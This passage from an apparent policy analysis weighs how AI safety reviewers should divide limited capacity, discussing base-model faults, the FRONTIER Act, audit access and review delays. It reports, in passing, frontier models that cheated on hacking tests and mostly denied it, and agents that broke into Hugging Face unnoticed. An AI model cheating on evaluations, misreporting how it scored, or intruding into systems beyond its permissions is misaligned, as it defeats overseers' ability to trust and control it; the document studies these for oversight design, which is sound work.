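| 50% | 8 | 64 |
| 30% | 12 | about 9 |

One very capable model should get most of the review capacity when its faults would do far more harm than those of other models and are hard to find. If reviews were very accurate, the reviewing body could check the model once or twice and then review other systems. The formula assumes that each review finds something the earlier ones could not, so the extra weeks have to go to new methods or deeper access. A second team that repeats the first team's tests will mostly miss the same faults.

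### Where other inspections are a poor guide

Port inspectors in the Paris MoU make more than 16,000 inspections a year, enough to compare the detention rates of individual flags. A body that reviews a dozen AI systems a year can't estimate much from its results, let alone train a risk score on them as researchers did with OSHA's records. It will have to rank systems by judgement and direct tests. But small numbers also make it practical to screen every system. At half a week each, screening 60 systems would take 30 weeks, compared with more than 8,000 weeks for the ship inspections. Having few systems therefore favours a light screen for all of them over a statistical score.

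Ship losses are usually separate events, but AI products often share a base model and can inherit its faults. Suppose the 60 releases use 10 base models, six releases to each, and all six faulty releases inherited their fault from the same base. Fully reviewing all 10 bases once takes 100 reviewer-weeks and has an 80% chance of exposing the fault in all six releases. This plan finds 4.8 faulty releases on average, more than any plan in the first table, and leaves 20 reviewer-weeks unused. But one time in five, the body misses all six. Thirty clean reviews of products that share a base are also much weaker evidence than thirty clean reviews of unrelated products.

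Products built on the same base model can share its faults, which is a reason to review base models in depth. Each product still needs a light check, because a developer can introduce a new fault when it trains the base further. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training. A model above the Act's computing threshold would therefore stay above it after any update, however small.

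AI systems also change faster than most things inspectors examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as a company's governance in depth, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the rest automatically.

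Rapid change in AI systems is a reason to save some of the 120 reviewer-weeks for after release. If the body followed the good ranking but kept 20 weeks for later checks, it would do two fewer full reviews and find about 0.5 fewer faults before release. That seems worthwhile if systems change several times a year.

Another difference is that a system may change its behavior when it is tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A reviewer therefore can't accept a score, or a model's account of how it got the score, without checking, though the finding doesn't prove that the models behave differently with customers. It also weakens the case for clearing a model because it failed an easy test, since that assumes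 the model showed its full ability.

Both problems are reasons to do fewer, deeper reviews and to monitor systems after release. How much access reviewers need depends on the question they are trying to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could see.

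| Audit task | Models under audit | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Catch a developer that reports false outputs | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to inner layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 large language models | Access to one inner layer, after which more added little |

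A reviewer without full access can sometimes make up for it with more queries or computing, but this helps much less when the worry is deception. Most of the models in the experiments were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models.

In practice, reviewers can get much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. That is under four reviewer-weeks, little more than a third of one full review in the example. The investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

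Finally, a penalty can make up for an inaccurate shop scale but not for a catastrophe. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the Act's reporting and verification rules. The Act aims to prevent catastrophes that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Even at the maximum rate, a single violation would have to continue for 1,000 days before the fines reached $1 billion, and a bankrupt company could not pay even that. Fines can still give developers a reason to file reports and admit auditors. But where the harm is irreversible, the review has to come before release, or before internal use if the harm could start there.

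### Who wants which kind of review?

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the government to review the most capable models before release, under the American AI Security Act. Gottheimer says the aim is to deploy AI safely, not to stop it, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar plan in 2025, in which the Department of Energy would test models above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked officials in May to withhold contracts from companies whose models fail a safety review.

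Supporters of compulsory review can point to how little developers notice on their own. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. They concluded that Congress could not rely on the companies' own testing and reporting, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The members did not choose between government and private reviewers.

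Opponents worry that a government could use this power for other purposes. In June, President Trump signed a voluntary order that gives officials a say in who gets early access to a model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that such moves could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A power to hold back releases would give officials more opportunity to target companies this way.

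The FRONTIER Act would give the deepest reviews to licensed private bodies. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says it concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance. The bill's summary sets out three tiers, with each tier also carrying the duties of the ones below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model |
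| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, so methods can improve without a new act. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke the licences of those that did poor work.

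The weak point is that each developer hires its own verifier. Raji and colleagues warn that auditors in other fields have lost their independence because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Under the bill, GAO would report on this every year, which may reveal a problem but would not prevent it. Government testers also miss problems. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked that systems could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Outside researchers helped expose the gap, which is a good reason to have more than one kind of reviewer.

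Others want at least a light check for everyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of outside audit for all frontier AI and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art. The basic level roughly matches the best current practice, while the deeper one relies less on what the company says and examines the whole organisation. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that public scores will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica. Light checks take little effort and give every developer some scrutiny. But a screen that misses the serious faults is worse than a lottery, as the drop from 4 faults to 0.7 in the example shows, and developers can train their models to do well on a public test.

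The Trump administration prefers voluntary review, as in its June order. In September Trump suggested that strict regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A voluntary system can start quickly and adapt without Congress, but critics say it changes little. Before the order, Hatheway argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, especially if the industry helps design it.

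California's law is somewhere in between. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The reasoning is that governments know too little to write good detailed rules now, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed. Mandatory disclosure produces evidence for better rules later, but it protects people in the meantime only if somebody checks the disclosures and acts on them.

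Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered another form of monitoring, in which outside evaluators get "ongoing, employee-like access" to a developer, including desks, badges and laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5. Such evaluators could catch problems well before launch, but they would use up a lot of scarce expertise on a few companies. A developer could also end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

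### Delay, small developers and missed deadlines

A month's delay costs a developer sales and keeps a useful product from customers. If the delay costs the developer and customers a total of $20 million (an invented figure), a review before release is easily worthwhile for the capable model, where it prevents $800 million of expected harm, but not for an ordinary system, where it prevents $4 million. The body could screen ordinary systems before release and review any doubtful ones afterwards, unless the screen raises the expected harm above the cost of waiting, in which case it would review the system before release.

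The length of the delay depends on how many models arrive together. The example body's two and a half or so full-time reviewers would need four weeks for one full review. If developers submitted three models in the same week and the reviewers took them in turn, the second review would be finished after eight weeks and the third after twelve. The June order allows up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware.

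The review of that third model would take longer than the 60 days the American AI Security Act allows with the extension, so the developer could release the model by default. Such a rule gives developers a reason to submit models when reviewers are busy. If release required approval, the model would have to wait the full twelve weeks, no matter how safe it was.

A better rule might allow default approval only for models that a light screen has cleared, and pause the review deadline while a developer withholds access that reviewers need. Reviewers should also take models in order of expected harm, largest first, rather than in order of arrival, so that any deadlines they miss are for the models with the least expected harm.

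The FRONTIER Act would avoid a review queue by letting developers release models without permission. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the government would have to justify the suspension if the developer asked for a hearing. This approach avoids delaying safe models, but it works only if someone finds the danger in time.

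Small developers have a different problem, because much of the work of preparing for a review is the same for companies of any size. If preparation costs $500,000 (again an invented figure), that is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $5 million. Mougan and colleagues argue that regulators should weigh the burden against the developer's capacity, while considering how far the developer caused its own difficulties.

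Most of the proposals exempt small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a review only for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier models or earn at least $500 million from AI. Jayapal's charter plan is the main exception. Broadband Breakfast reports that the plan would require companies to renew their charters every ten years.

Exemptions based on size become riskier as dangerous abilities get cheaper to build. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise its thresholds, but the summary of the Act lists no power to lower them. A publicly funded light screen for everyone would be a cheaper safeguard than full reviews for everyone. A small developer would have to give reviewers access for a few days, and would face the cost of a full review only if the screen gave reviewers a reason to look further.
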